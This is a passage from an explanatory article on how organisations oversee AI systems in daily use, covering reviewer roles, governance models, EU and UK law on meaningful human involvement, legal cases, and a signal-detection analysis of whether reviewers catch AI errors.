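# Human oversight of AI in daily operation: reviewers, business-unit owners, champions and incident reporting

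## Who oversees an AI system once it is in use

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system produces and stepping in when something is wrong. Developers do some of this before release, when they train and test the model. The rest begins once a hospital, a bank or a town council puts the system to use and its staff deal with the outputs every day. It is not always obvious who there has to check the outputs and who has to answer for the results.

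The European Commission's *Article 3*, part of the EU's AI Act, defines a provider as a person or body that develops or commissions an AI system and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for private use. A hospital that builds an AI system for its own wards is both provider and deployer.

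The deployer is mainly responsible for day-to-day oversight, but the provider decides much of it in advance. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The provider must build oversight measures into the product, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

### An invented hospital

A hypothetical hospital receives 1,000 referral letters a week from family doctors, and an AI tool marks each one as urgent or routine. The tool gets 2% of them wrong, which is 20 letters a week, or 1,040 a year. A patient whose letter points to cancer may wait months because the tool marked her as routine, or a patient with a mild complaint may take an urgent appointment that somebody else needed.

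A clinician is the reviewer, who checks the tool's individual outputs (here, its marks) and accepts, changes or rejects them. The head of outpatients is the business-unit owner, the named manager in the unit using the tool who answers for its use and results. A nurse with some extra training serves as champion. She promotes responsible use of AI among her colleagues alongside her ordinary job, but has no decision-making power. A central AI team sets the rules for every department and gives advice. The hospital's internal auditors examine whether management's controls work.

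| Role | At the invented hospital | Sees | May decide, on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | The company that sells the tool | Its own test results, and the faults that customers report | The tool's design, updates and instructions |
| Deployer | The hospital, through its board | Reports from managers and auditors | Whether to use the tool at all, and for what |
| Reviewer | A clinician | One letter at a time, with the tool's mark | Whether that mark stands |
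| Business-unit owner | The head of outpatients | Weekly counts, waiting times, complaints, what staff tell him | How the clinic uses the tool, how much time reviewers get, whether to suspend it there |
| Champion | A trained nurse | Colleagues' habits, questions and shortcuts | Nothing binding; she advises and passes problems on |
| Central AI team | A small group serving all departments | A list of the systems in use, and whatever departments report | The rules, and whether a new use passes review |
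| Internal audit | The hospital's auditors | Any record or person they ask for | What to examine and report; nothing about running the tool |

The clinician is the only one who routinely reads the letters, and she cannot take the tool out of use. The head of outpatients can, but he mostly receives counts and complaints. Any control the hospital has over the tool depends on information getting from her to him.

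### A working definition, and three layers

Regulators and researchers have used the phrase "human oversight" loosely. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), written by twenty researchers from computer science, psychology, law and neighbouring fields, defines it as "deliberate human activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating risks" that arise when people use an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. They may have technical support, and they often share the work across an organisation. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

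Oversight must be deliberate, so an organisation has to give someone the task and train them for it. A colleague who happens to notice a mistake does not count. To show that the oversight is also effective, the hospital would need more than the clinician's job description. It would have to show that fewer patients come to harm than if she were not there.

Gaube and colleagues describe three ways to meet that test, from easiest to hardest. A person can take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. A person can detect wrong outputs and decide whether to overrule them, as the hospital wants its clinician to do. Or the person and the system can complement each other well enough to outperform either alone.

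They also divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do damage; in their example from radiology, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. Systemic oversight looks across many cases, over days or weeks, and changes the system or the work around it. Senior radiologists and safety staff might study how often the tool raises an alert and where their colleagues keep overruling it, and they have the authority to restrict or suspend its use. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to demand that a model be retrained. (The paper's definition has compliance staff monitoring in real time, though in its own radiology case they work from periodic audits and notices of serious incidents.)

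The layers matter because some faults do not show in a single case. Suppose the invented hospital's tool marks too many letters from one family practice as routine because the doctors there write tersely. To the clinician, each of these letters looks like an ordinary borderline call. Someone who compared the marks across practices would see the pattern within weeks but would not know which of this morning's patients needed help, so the hospital needs both kinds of review.

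A layer is a set of roles, and one person may hold several. For example, a radiologist can use a diagnostic tool, overrule it on one scan and report a recurring fault to the people who manage it. This flexibility can also lead overseers to leave the job to each other. Gaube and colleagues found this risk between two formally appointed overseers when they wrote down who decides what in a hiring system. They tried their framework on hiring, air traffic control, insulin pumps and radiology by filling in a template for each. The exercise shows that people can use the template to find gaps, but not that oversight arranged this way prevents harm.

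### Override, escalation and automation bias

An override is a reviewer's decision to change or reject what the system produced. The clinician reads a letter, disagrees with "routine" and changes it to "urgent". Under Article 14, the people who oversee high-risk systems must be able to disregard or reverse an output, decline to use the system in a given situation, and stop it. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data-protection supervisor, uses the word "operator" only for someone with proper training and enough authority to override the system.

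An override corrects one referral but leaves the tool unchanged. If the clinician has corrected four letters from the same practice since Monday, she needs to escalate the problem to someone with more authority or expertise. She tells the head of outpatients, who can suspend the tool for that practice's letters and report the fault to the provider. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, this moves the problem from the real-time layer to the systemic layer.

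Both moves depend on her noticing that something is wrong, which automation bias makes harder. This is the tendency to follow an automated system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The letter mentions weight loss and blood, but the tool has marked it routine, and the clinician, who has already read eighty letters that afternoon, leaves it as routine. This can happen even to a diligent, well-trained clinician, because the tool is right 49 times out of 50 and agreeing with it is usually correct. A clinician who always agreed would handle 980 letters a week correctly but catch none of the 20 errors.

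Under Article 14, the provider must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not reduce the bias much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias, and that it divides responsibility unevenly between providers and deployers. The deployer controls much of the context, including how many letters a clinician has to read in a morning.

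### Hub and spoke

The hub-and-spoke model is a compromise between central and local oversight. A central team, the hub, sets standards, reviews sensitive uses and supplies tools and training. People inside each unit, the spokes, apply the standards to their own work and report problems to the hub. The model combines the two because a central team knows the rules and the technology but may never have worked in a clinic, for example, while clinic staff know their patients but may interpret the rules in their own way.

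Stanford HAI's *Translating Centralized AI Principles Into Localized Practice* (2026) describes a year-long study at LVMH, a luxury-goods group with 75 subsidiaries and a single charter for the responsible use of AI. From more than 50 interviews and a review of documents, the researchers found that business units interpreted and applied the charter in significantly different ways, partly because norms and regulations differ between sectors and countries. At group level, the scheme they developed with LVMH keeps a charter, common templates and a checklist for high-risk uses. A central advisory group provides tools and training, and the units monitor their own systems and report incidents. LVMH belongs to the affiliates programme that supported the research, and the article reports no test of whether the scheme works.

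In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team* ("RAI" is responsible AI), 11 of the 12 experts on a panel also favoured some mixture of central and local management. The article warns that unless an organisation defines the central team's decision rights, the team will have responsibility without the authority to act on it. The same warning applies to every role in the hospital's table.

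The spokes' duties vary a good deal. Microsoft, in training material about its own governance, describes an Office of Responsible AI that maintains company-wide rules and reviews sensitive uses. A senior leadership team above it handles the hardest decisions. Leaders in the engineering and field teams nominate "Responsible AI Champs", who do this work on top of full-time jobs. The Champs advise colleagues and escalate doubtful cases, and they are meant to inform decision-makers "instead of policing" them.

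The software company GitLab puts a layer of management between its central team and its champions. In *Hub & Spoke & Hub*, a page of GitLab's public handbook, each function has a senior "AI Transformation Owner" who decides which uses of AI come first. The central team chooses the platforms and reviews security, data and governance. Champions spend 5 to 10% of their time on the role, mostly looking for new uses, piloting them and coaching teammates. That makes them more like adoption champions, employees whose task is to get colleagues to use AI more, than like the hospital's nurse. None of the nine entries in GitLab's summary of decision rights covers taking a system out of use.

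### The three lines model

Unlike either company's description, the three lines model includes an independent auditor. The model is also older, as financial supervisors were describing something like it around 1999. In this model, the unit that takes a risk manages it, a separate function supports and challenges that unit, and internal audit examines the work of both and reports to the board.

The standard account comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body. The IIA (2020) revised the model widely known as the "three lines of defense", and it updated the paper in September 2024. The lines are roles rather than departments, so one team or person may do work that belongs to two of them. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) applies the model to organisations that provide AI, with the department that develops and operates the system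 as the first line, risk management as the second and internal audit as the third. The lines fall slightly differently in an organisation that deploys AI. At the invented hospital, the first line is the outpatient department, including the clinician and the head of outpatients, because a wrong mark causes harm there. The central AI team is the second line and the auditors are the third. The nurse works in the first line but gives the kind of advice that belongs to the second, which the model permits.

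Under the IIA's rules, people in first-line roles stay responsible for managing risk whatever the second line does, so the head of outpatients cannot defend a bad month by saying that the central team approved the tool. The rules also require auditors to stay independent by making no management decisions and by declining to vouch for anything they recently ran. An auditor who managed the hospital's AI rules last year could not give the board independent assurance about them this year.

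The three lines of defense model is widely used. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, in which 75% of those who knew the model said that their organisation followed it. Schuett describes how AI companies could adopt the model, but found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The better evidence covers only internal audit, and some of it is weak. In one survey of 37 chief audit executives, for example, managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of units that had no audit. Schuett still thinks it plausible that the model can work, depending on how an organisation carries it out.

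Two of the criticisms he collects fit the hospital closely. One is that when several people are in charge, nobody may be in charge in practice. The other is that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show. The hospital's central AI team, for instance, knows the outpatient department through figures that the department itself compiles.

The hospital can therefore fill every role on the chart and still not know whether these people control the system or only appear to. The clinician may find most of the 20 errors each week, and the head of outpatients may hear about the terse letters within days and suspend the tool until the provider has fixed it. With the same chart, the clinician may instead click through the marks without checking them, the head of outpatients may take an override rate close to zero for good news, and the auditors may confirm that a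 reviewer is in post. Gaube and colleagues call this second case an illusion of human control, in which people have the responsibility for preventing harm but not the means.

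## What makes human oversight meaningful

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) holds that the purpose of overseeing an AI system is mainly to reduce risk. A person can reliably prevent a harm only if some action would avert it (causal power), she is able to carry out that action (self-control), she knows when to do so (epistemic access), and she wants to (fitting intentions). The paper considers her oversight effective if and only if she meets all four conditions.

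### Four conditions, and how each can fail

Causal power is the power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much of it a person needs depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, while someone checking a tool that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report faults to the provider. Sterz and colleagues rule out a "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that does not work. The clinician at the invented hospital would have a pseudo-option if she changed a letter from "routine" to "urgent" after the booking software had copied the tool's mark, and the software did not check for later changes. The patient would still wait for months, while the hospital's records would show a successful override. An unattractive option still counts as real. If the clinician could fix the booking with a twenty-minute phone call,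 she would have causal power, though she might not use it often.

Epistemic access means knowing enough to act well. The clinician needs to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how to intervene and what would follow, though her knowledge need not be perfect. Suppose the referral letter has two pages and the tool has read only the first. She sees a summary of page one beside the mark "routine", but the letter mentions the patient's weight loss and blood on page two. She is alert and has every power she needs, yet she agrees with the tool because everything on her screen supports it.

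A person has self-control if she can choose any of the courses open to her and follow it through. She has to be in her right mind, free to act, and able to keep her attention on the work. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who monitors a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. At the hospital, the clinician may have both pages on the screen and still not take in the second, because this is the eightieth letter of the afternoon.

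Fitting intentions are the hardest of the four to observe. The overseer must want to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other people's interests. At the extreme, a racist who oversees a university's admissions tool could use his override to mark down applicants of colour. Ordinary conflicts of interest are probably far more common. The clinician might think a borderline letter is probably urgent but let "routine" stand because the department has used up this week's urgent appointments and her manager has been complaining about it. She may also leave some wrong marks alone if she must write a report each time she overrides the tool but never when she agrees with it.

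In all four versions the same patient waits too long, but the hospital would have to fix a different thing in each: the booking software, the screen, the workload or the pressure over appointments. Training the clinician would not fix the booking software. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to the design of jobs and interfaces, concedes that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly. Making the work more satisfying might make bad oversight less likely.

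Sterz and colleagues' account of moral responsibility consists of the first three conditions. A clinician who never had the chance to see page two is therefore not morally responsible for missing what was on it, even if her name is on the record. Several people can share responsibility, so the head of outpatients may also be partly responsible if he knew about the fault and could have fixed it.

This argument is conceptual, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave its key words, "sufficient" and "fitting", vague because different jobs need different amounts of knowledge and power. They don't say how much is enough, so their conditions are more useful for finding faults in an arrangement than for certifying that it has none. *Don't blame me* (2026) provides some experimental support for the link with responsibility. Participants oversaw a drone that crashed, and those who had no meaningful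 choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. Taking away someone's power may therefore also weaken their sense that they understand the situation, though people who feel less knowledgeable don't necessarily miss more errors.

### What the law requires

Sterz and colleagues treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms, but the law uses them for somewhat different purposes. Under the EU's AI Act, where the concern is risk, people must be able to oversee high-risk systems "effectively". In data-protection law, the issue is whether a person took a "meaningful" part in a decision or a machine made it alone.

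Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest to the four conditions of causal power, epistemic access, self-control and appropriate intentions. It aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to override and stop a system, understand its capacities and limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its outputs correctly. Sterz and colleagues match the powers to override and stop to causal power and self-control, and the understanding to epistemic access. They also find that the article's list covers a system's outputs but omits its inputs, such as a document's unread second page. The article barely addresses intentions, since the law regulates what people do rather than why they do it, although the Act's penalties give organisations a reason to comply.

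The list applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider's obligations will vary by system. European standards bodies are to write the technical detail. A provider that follows their standards is legally presumed to comply, but a court could still find the oversight ineffective. Under Article 26, the deployer is responsible for ensuring that the clinician has the competence, authority and support to use what the provider has designed.

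Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as the law firm Mills & Reeve paraphrases it in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). The exceptions, for contracts, legal authorisation and consent, come with safeguards. Because the article covers only "solely" automated decisions, an organisation can avoid it by involving a person. Courts have therefore had to decide how much involvement is enough.

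The Court of Justice of the EU dealt with part of that question in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks. A woman whose loan application had been refused by a bank wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Having an employee handle the refusal does not by itself change that. The Court did not define "strongly". If twenty of every thousand marks were wrong and the hospital's clinicians changed only one, a patient's lawyer could argue that the tool was making the decisions.

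In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the role of human reviewers in Uber's decisions to deactivate several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber had not spoken to the drivers first, and they wanted information about how it had decided. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, Uber said that members of its Risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand. The court found that Uber had not shown this to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber could not point to any case in which the team had contacted a driver after a first warning and used the conversation to decide whether to close the account. The lower court had accepted Uber's human reviewers, but the appeal judges overturned that finding (Fountain Court Chambers, 2023). Three of the four drivers won on their requests for information, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*.

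The ruling put the burden on the company to show what its reviewers did, which an organisation chart could not do. In 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority went further and fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from 171 French drivers. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* records that Uber has ended the violations and appealed against the fine. Biçer (2026) notes in *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions* that Uber also told reporters that people are now involved in such decisions.

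The UK has kept the idea of meaningful involvement while loosening the rule around it. New Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive regime with safeguards. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, explains the phrase in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person involved should:

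- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take account of the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

She should do this for every decision, before it takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of how she was involved. Designing the system does not count as involvement, and neither do occasional spot checks, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. This guidance is still a draft in the ICO's version of 31 March 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* dates the statutory code that will follow to 2027 or later. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations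 implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

A hospital whose clinician could not change a mark would fail all of these tests. But on a plain reading, a hospital could pass each of them and still miss most of the 20 wrong letters a week.

| Test | How the invented hospital might pass and still miss the wrong letters |
|---|---|
| Article 14 of the AI Act | The tool has a clear manual, a working override and a warning about automation bias. The clinician has twenty seconds a letter. |
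| GDPR Article 22 after SCHUFA | The clinician gives the tool's mark little weight, and makes just as many mistakes of her own. |
| Amsterdam ruling on Uber | The hospital produces dozens of cases in which clinicians phoned the patient and changed the mark. Few of them were among the wrong ones. |
| ICO draft guidance | A trained clinician with full authority opens every letter before the booking goes out, and is too tired to take in the later ones. |

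The rule against spot checks can conflict with the aim of reducing risk. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a reviewer may understand her cases better if software first filters out those that plainly need no attention. Suppose the hospital's clinicians have about 33 hours a week for referrals. They could spend two minutes on each of the 1,000 letters, or ten minutes on each of the 200 most doubtful ones. If the filter is good, the second arrangement might well catch more errors. But under the ICO's draft, the other 800 marks would have had no meaningful human involvement, and the hospital would have to treat them as automated decisions wherever they significantly affect a patient. Safeguards alone would not make those decisions lawful, because referral letters contain health data, which UK law specially protects. Without each patient's explicit consent, the hospital would have to meet a condition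 of substantial public interest, and the decision would have to be either necessary for a contract with the patient or required or authorised by law.

### Twelve flawed assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in its TechDispatch *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), lists twelve assumptions about oversight that it considers flawed. Two about the technology are that a system will only meet the conditions its designers planned for, and that it will hand unusual cases over to a person. Seven are about how people and systems interact. Organisations assume that automation leaves human judgement unaffected, that a decision is no longer automated once a person supervises it, and that operators have the authority to decide. They also assume that people and machines do better together, that operators have workable ways to override the system, that explanations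 improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a system's defects. The last three, about people, are that operators know what to do, are able to do it, and have fitting intentions.

Several of these went wrong together in Poland, where the public employment service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could formally override it, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Where managers forbade them, advisers had little or none of the causal power that Sterz and colleagues require, despite their formal authority.

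The assumption that oversight can make up for defects matters most when an organisation is deciding whether to buy a system. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in some cases. According to the EDPS, its providers had counted on oncologists to catch the errors, but many lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the system. Providers can therefore treat the availability of a reviewer as a reason to release a poor product. Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS wants the deployer to presume that the system is acting autonomously and to arrange oversight accordingly.

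Of operators themselves the EDPS asks for expertise and fitting intentions, including an active effort to make decisions fair and respectful of fundamental rights. It adopts Sterz and colleagues' conditions but restates self-control as "agency", the ability to override when appropriate. That wording loses the tired clinician, who is perfectly able to override and does not notice that she should. (The briefing does cover her elsewhere, under the assumption that operators are able to do the task.)

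The EDPS says employers should share the burden with operators by giving them decent working conditions and enough time, and by making sure that nobody fears the consequences of overriding the system. It cites a study that suggests why employees' good intentions are hard to rely on. The EU's Joint Research Centre ran experiments on hiring and lending recommendations with 1,400 professionals, who were no more inclined to follow a fair system than an unfair one and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

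The EDPS uses Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, as its example of intentions going wrong. The system compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and produced debt notices where the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. The EDPS's cases show that these failures happen but not how often, since they are brief summaries of other people's investigations, and several involve no AI.

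### A hard case: nH Predict

The American dispute over nH Predict also concerns staff targets, but in this case the company maintains that doctors made the decisions. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, used this algorithm to estimate how long older patients would need nursing-home care after leaving hospital. Staff could depart from the estimate. In November 2023 the health-news outlet STAT News reported, from internal documents and interviews with former employees, that managers had set a target for that year of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Former employees said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal.

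UnitedHealth replied that the tool was a guide to the care a patient might need and did not make coverage decisions. It said those decisions followed Medicare's criteria and that physicians made the denials. Patients' families sued in federal court in Minnesota. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of their claims but let the breach of contract claims continue. The insurer had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would decide insurance claims, so the case depends partly on whether they did, which the ruling did not settle.

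If STAT's account is right, the staff had very little room to depart from the projected length of stay, since 1% of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. If managers applied the target as an average over a caseload, an employee could keep one patient longer than projected only if another went home sooner.

By Sterz and colleagues' definitions, these employees still had causal power, since an option with bad consequences is still an option. An employee who knew that a patient needed another week would also have had epistemic access. The target damaged the fourth condition, fitting intentions, by giving staff a reason to care about the estimate instead of the patient. One could also argue that an employee who fears for her job is not free to act, and so lacks self-control too. Either way, it would be odd to blame the employee's character, because although fitting intentions are a property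 of the person, her employer did much to shape hers.

Paying for days that nobody needs is a real cost to the insurer, and fitting intentions allow for weighing other interests. If the estimates were good and staff had been extending stays out of habit, managers would have had grounds to push back. But a target for closeness to the estimate rewards agreement whether or not the estimate is right. Managers who wanted accuracy could have checked how patients fared after discharge and given staff credit for departures from the estimate that turned out well.

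Physicians signed the refusals, but whether that was meaningful oversight depends on whether they read the patient's full record, how much time they had, which cases reached them, and how often they approved a longer stay than the algorithm had projected. These are much the same facts that Uber failed to produce about its team in Kraków.

### Presence, approval and legal responsibility

When asked about oversight, organisations often show that a person was present, because that is easier to document than what the person did. Uber had a Risk team, but the Amsterdam court wanted to know what the team had done. At the hospital, a rota can show that a clinician was on duty for every letter, including those whose second page she never saw.

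Approving a decision leaves a better record than being present does. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* distinguishes someone who can exercise real influence over a decision before it applies from someone who applies the system's outcome without considering whether it was appropriate. Both click the same button and leave similar log entries. To tell them apart, a hospital would need to know what information the clinician had, how long she spent on the decision, and what happened to the booking when she disagreed.

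Legal responsibility means answering to a court or a regulator, and it can fall on someone who had no control over the outcome. The hospital may have to compensate the patient even if no clinician could have caught the mistake. Sterz and colleagues warn against using their account of moral responsibility as a blueprint for law, because legal definitions vary by field and country. Making the clinician legally answerable for every mark might make her more careful, but it would not put page two on her screen, and she could be blamed for a fault that only the provider or her managers could have fixed.

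## Whether reviewers catch the errors of AI systems and agents

A clinician at the invented hospital may have both pages of a letter on her screen, plenty of time and full authority, and still leave a wrong mark alone or change a correct one. Counting these two mistakes separately, as in signal detection theory, shows whether her review does more good than harm.

### Hits and false alarms

The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer catches. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of right outputs that she wrongly rejects. Neither means much alone, since a clinician who changed every mark would have a hit rate of 100%. Her ability to tell wrong marks from right ones is her sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"):

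d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, where 50% is zero, higher rates are positive and lower rates are negative. Someone who changes marks at random catches wrong ones (H) and spoils right ones (F) at the same rate, so her d′ is zero. If a clinician simply becomes more suspicious, H and F rise together and d′ stays about the same. To raise d′, she needs better information, more time or more skill.

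Suppose an AI tool marks 1,000 letters for a hospital in a week, 20 of them wrongly. A reviewer catches 60% of the wrong marks and wrongly changes 5% of the right ones. Since z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.05) is −1.64, her d′ is about 1.9, far better than guessing. She corrects 12 of the wrong marks but also changes 49 of the 980 right ones. With the 8 errors she missed, the hospital now has 57 wrong marks instead of 20.

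This happens because the tool gives her so many right marks to spoil. If p is the share of outputs that the system gets wrong, the share still wrong after review is p(1 − H), the errors she missed, plus (1 − p)F, the right marks she spoiled. When both kinds of error cost the same, review helps only if

p(1 − H) + (1 − p)F < p

which simplifies to

pH > (1 − p)F

She has to correct more marks than she spoils. With an error rate of 2%, her hit rate must be more than 49 times her false-alarm rate, but it is only 12 times as high. If she still caught 12 errors, she would break even by wrongly changing 12 of the 980 right marks, a false-alarm rate of about 1.2%.

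The same clinician would reduce the errors of a less accurate tool. If it got 100 of 1,000 letters wrong, she would correct 60 of the wrong marks and spoil 45 of the right ones, leaving 85 errors. Her review reduces errors only when the tool is wrong more than about 7.7% of the time. So as a provider improves its product, a reviewer who used to remove errors overall can start adding them, even though she works the same way as before.

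Treating all errors as equally harmful is a strong assumption for a hospital, where a delayed cancer diagnosis is far worse than a wasted urgent appointment. The clinician's review would still be worth having if the errors she corrected were, on average, more than about four times as harmful as the ones she introduced. That depends on which way she errs. If most of the 49 are routine letters that she marked urgent to be safe, the harm is a longer queue for urgent appointments. The harm is much worse if she has been downgrading urgent letters.

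She could also intervene less. If her d′ is still 1.9 and missing an error is as bad as changing a correct mark, her best policy is to change a mark only when the evidence is overwhelming. She would then change about four letters a week, roughly three rightly and one wrongly, and the errors would fall from 20 to between 18 and 19. A reviewer who hardly ever overrides a good tool may therefore be acting sensibly, but she still leaves most of its errors in place.

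The hospital might do better if a second clinician checked every letter whose mark the first wants to change. That is 61 letters a week, of which 12 are marked wrongly and 49 correctly. Suppose the second clinician is no better than the first, so she agrees with 60% of the good changes and 5% of the bad ones. If the hospital changes a mark only when both agree, it corrects about 7 errors a week and introduces 2 or 3 new ones.

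| Arrangement | Errors corrected | Right marks spoiled | Wrong marks left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| One clinician, H = 60%, F = 5% | 12 | 49 | 57 |
| The same clinician, changing only near-certain cases | 2.7 | 1.3 | 18.6 |
| One clinician, then a second check of her 61 changes | 7.2 | 2.5 | 15.3 |

The second clinician has an easier job because a fifth of her letters have a wrong mark, compared with one in fifty in the original pile. At two minutes a letter, her work adds about two hours a week. She can't catch the 8 errors that her colleague never flagged. The calculation also assumes that the two clinicians err independently. If both misread the same terse letters, or if the second tends to defer to the first, more of the 49 mistakes will get through.

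### Experiments on error detection

In practice, how well reviewers do depends a good deal on how good the system is. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did somewhat worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them helped where people were better than the system, but where the system was better, adding people made the results worse, as the arithmetic above would predict. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review of later medical work, reports that physicians also raise false alarms, frequently dismissing accurate suggestions in favour of their own first impressions.

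Those experiments mostly concern systems that perform at a steady level. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a system that people have reason to trust starts to fail. In the experiment, 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI classifier. The researchers told them that the classifier had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its advice by hand so that it was right 90% of the time in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and never in the fourth. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra clue that the system was malfunctioning.

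Participants' accuracy fell with the classifier's, from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. All the advice in the last block was wrong, so participants caught 58% of the errors and accepted the other 42%. In the first block, they rejected too much correct advice. Accepting everything would have scored 90%, so to average 81% they must have rejected at least 10% of the classifier's right answers, and about 21% if they caught every one of its errors.

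Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards for successful oversight. The person and the system together should outperform the system alone, or they should at least do no worse than the person alone. Participants did not meet the first standard while the classifier was good. After the classifier deteriorated, they outperformed it but did worse than people in the same trial did without advice.

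After the experiment, 6 of the 48 participants mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said they had noticed changes when the researchers asked directly. Participants became less confident in their own classifications as the classifier's accuracy fell, even though their unassisted performance did not decline. The researchers tentatively suggest that people doubted themselves before they doubted the AI.

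The trial's results may not generalise far. The paper calls all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Participants had no patient in front of them and no other clinical information, and they all went through the four blocks in the same order. Real faults are likely to be subtler than those of a classifier that is always wrong, and clinicians on a ward are busier than volunteers in a quiet room, so the trial may well overstate how well human oversight works.

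A study of a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. Staff there decide which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate, and a tool shows them a risk score for each. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when it displayed a wrong score, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. These staff were experienced, were doing their usual job, and could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records, whereas the heart-sound participants had one recording and a picture of it. The hotline study is observational and covers a single tool, but it shows that reviewers can correct a faulty system without being told about the fault.

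### Forming a view first

One popular remedy for automation bias is to require reviewers to record their own judgment before they see the system's output, a type of intervention psychologists call cognitive forcing. The hope is that a clinician who has already written "urgent" will treat the tool's "routine" rating as a second opinion instead of a starting point.

In a trial by Schlicker and colleagues, half of the participants classified each sound before seeing the advice and could then revise their answer. The other half saw the advice from the start. Answering first did not improve performance overall, and in the last block those who answered first scored 52%, compared with 65% for the others. With only 24 people in each group, this difference might not appear in a larger trial. But the initial answers of those who answered first were as accurate in the last block as in the first, and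 they then changed right answers to wrong ones after seeing the advice.

The participants seem to have made good independent judgments and later abandoned them. An organisation could instead record the reviewer's first judgment and send disagreements to a second reviewer, rather than asking the first to reconsider. The trial did not test this. According to the paper, regular independent assessment may also help clinicians keep their diagnostic skills, which a single session could not show.

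Explanations are another common remedy. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), Nicolas Spatola cites a Stanford HAI analysis that found explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when following the explanation takes less effort than doing the task and the user has a reason to check. A two-page explanation of why the tool marked a two-page letter as routine would probably fail the first condition, since reading the letter itself would take no more effort.

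### When errors are rare

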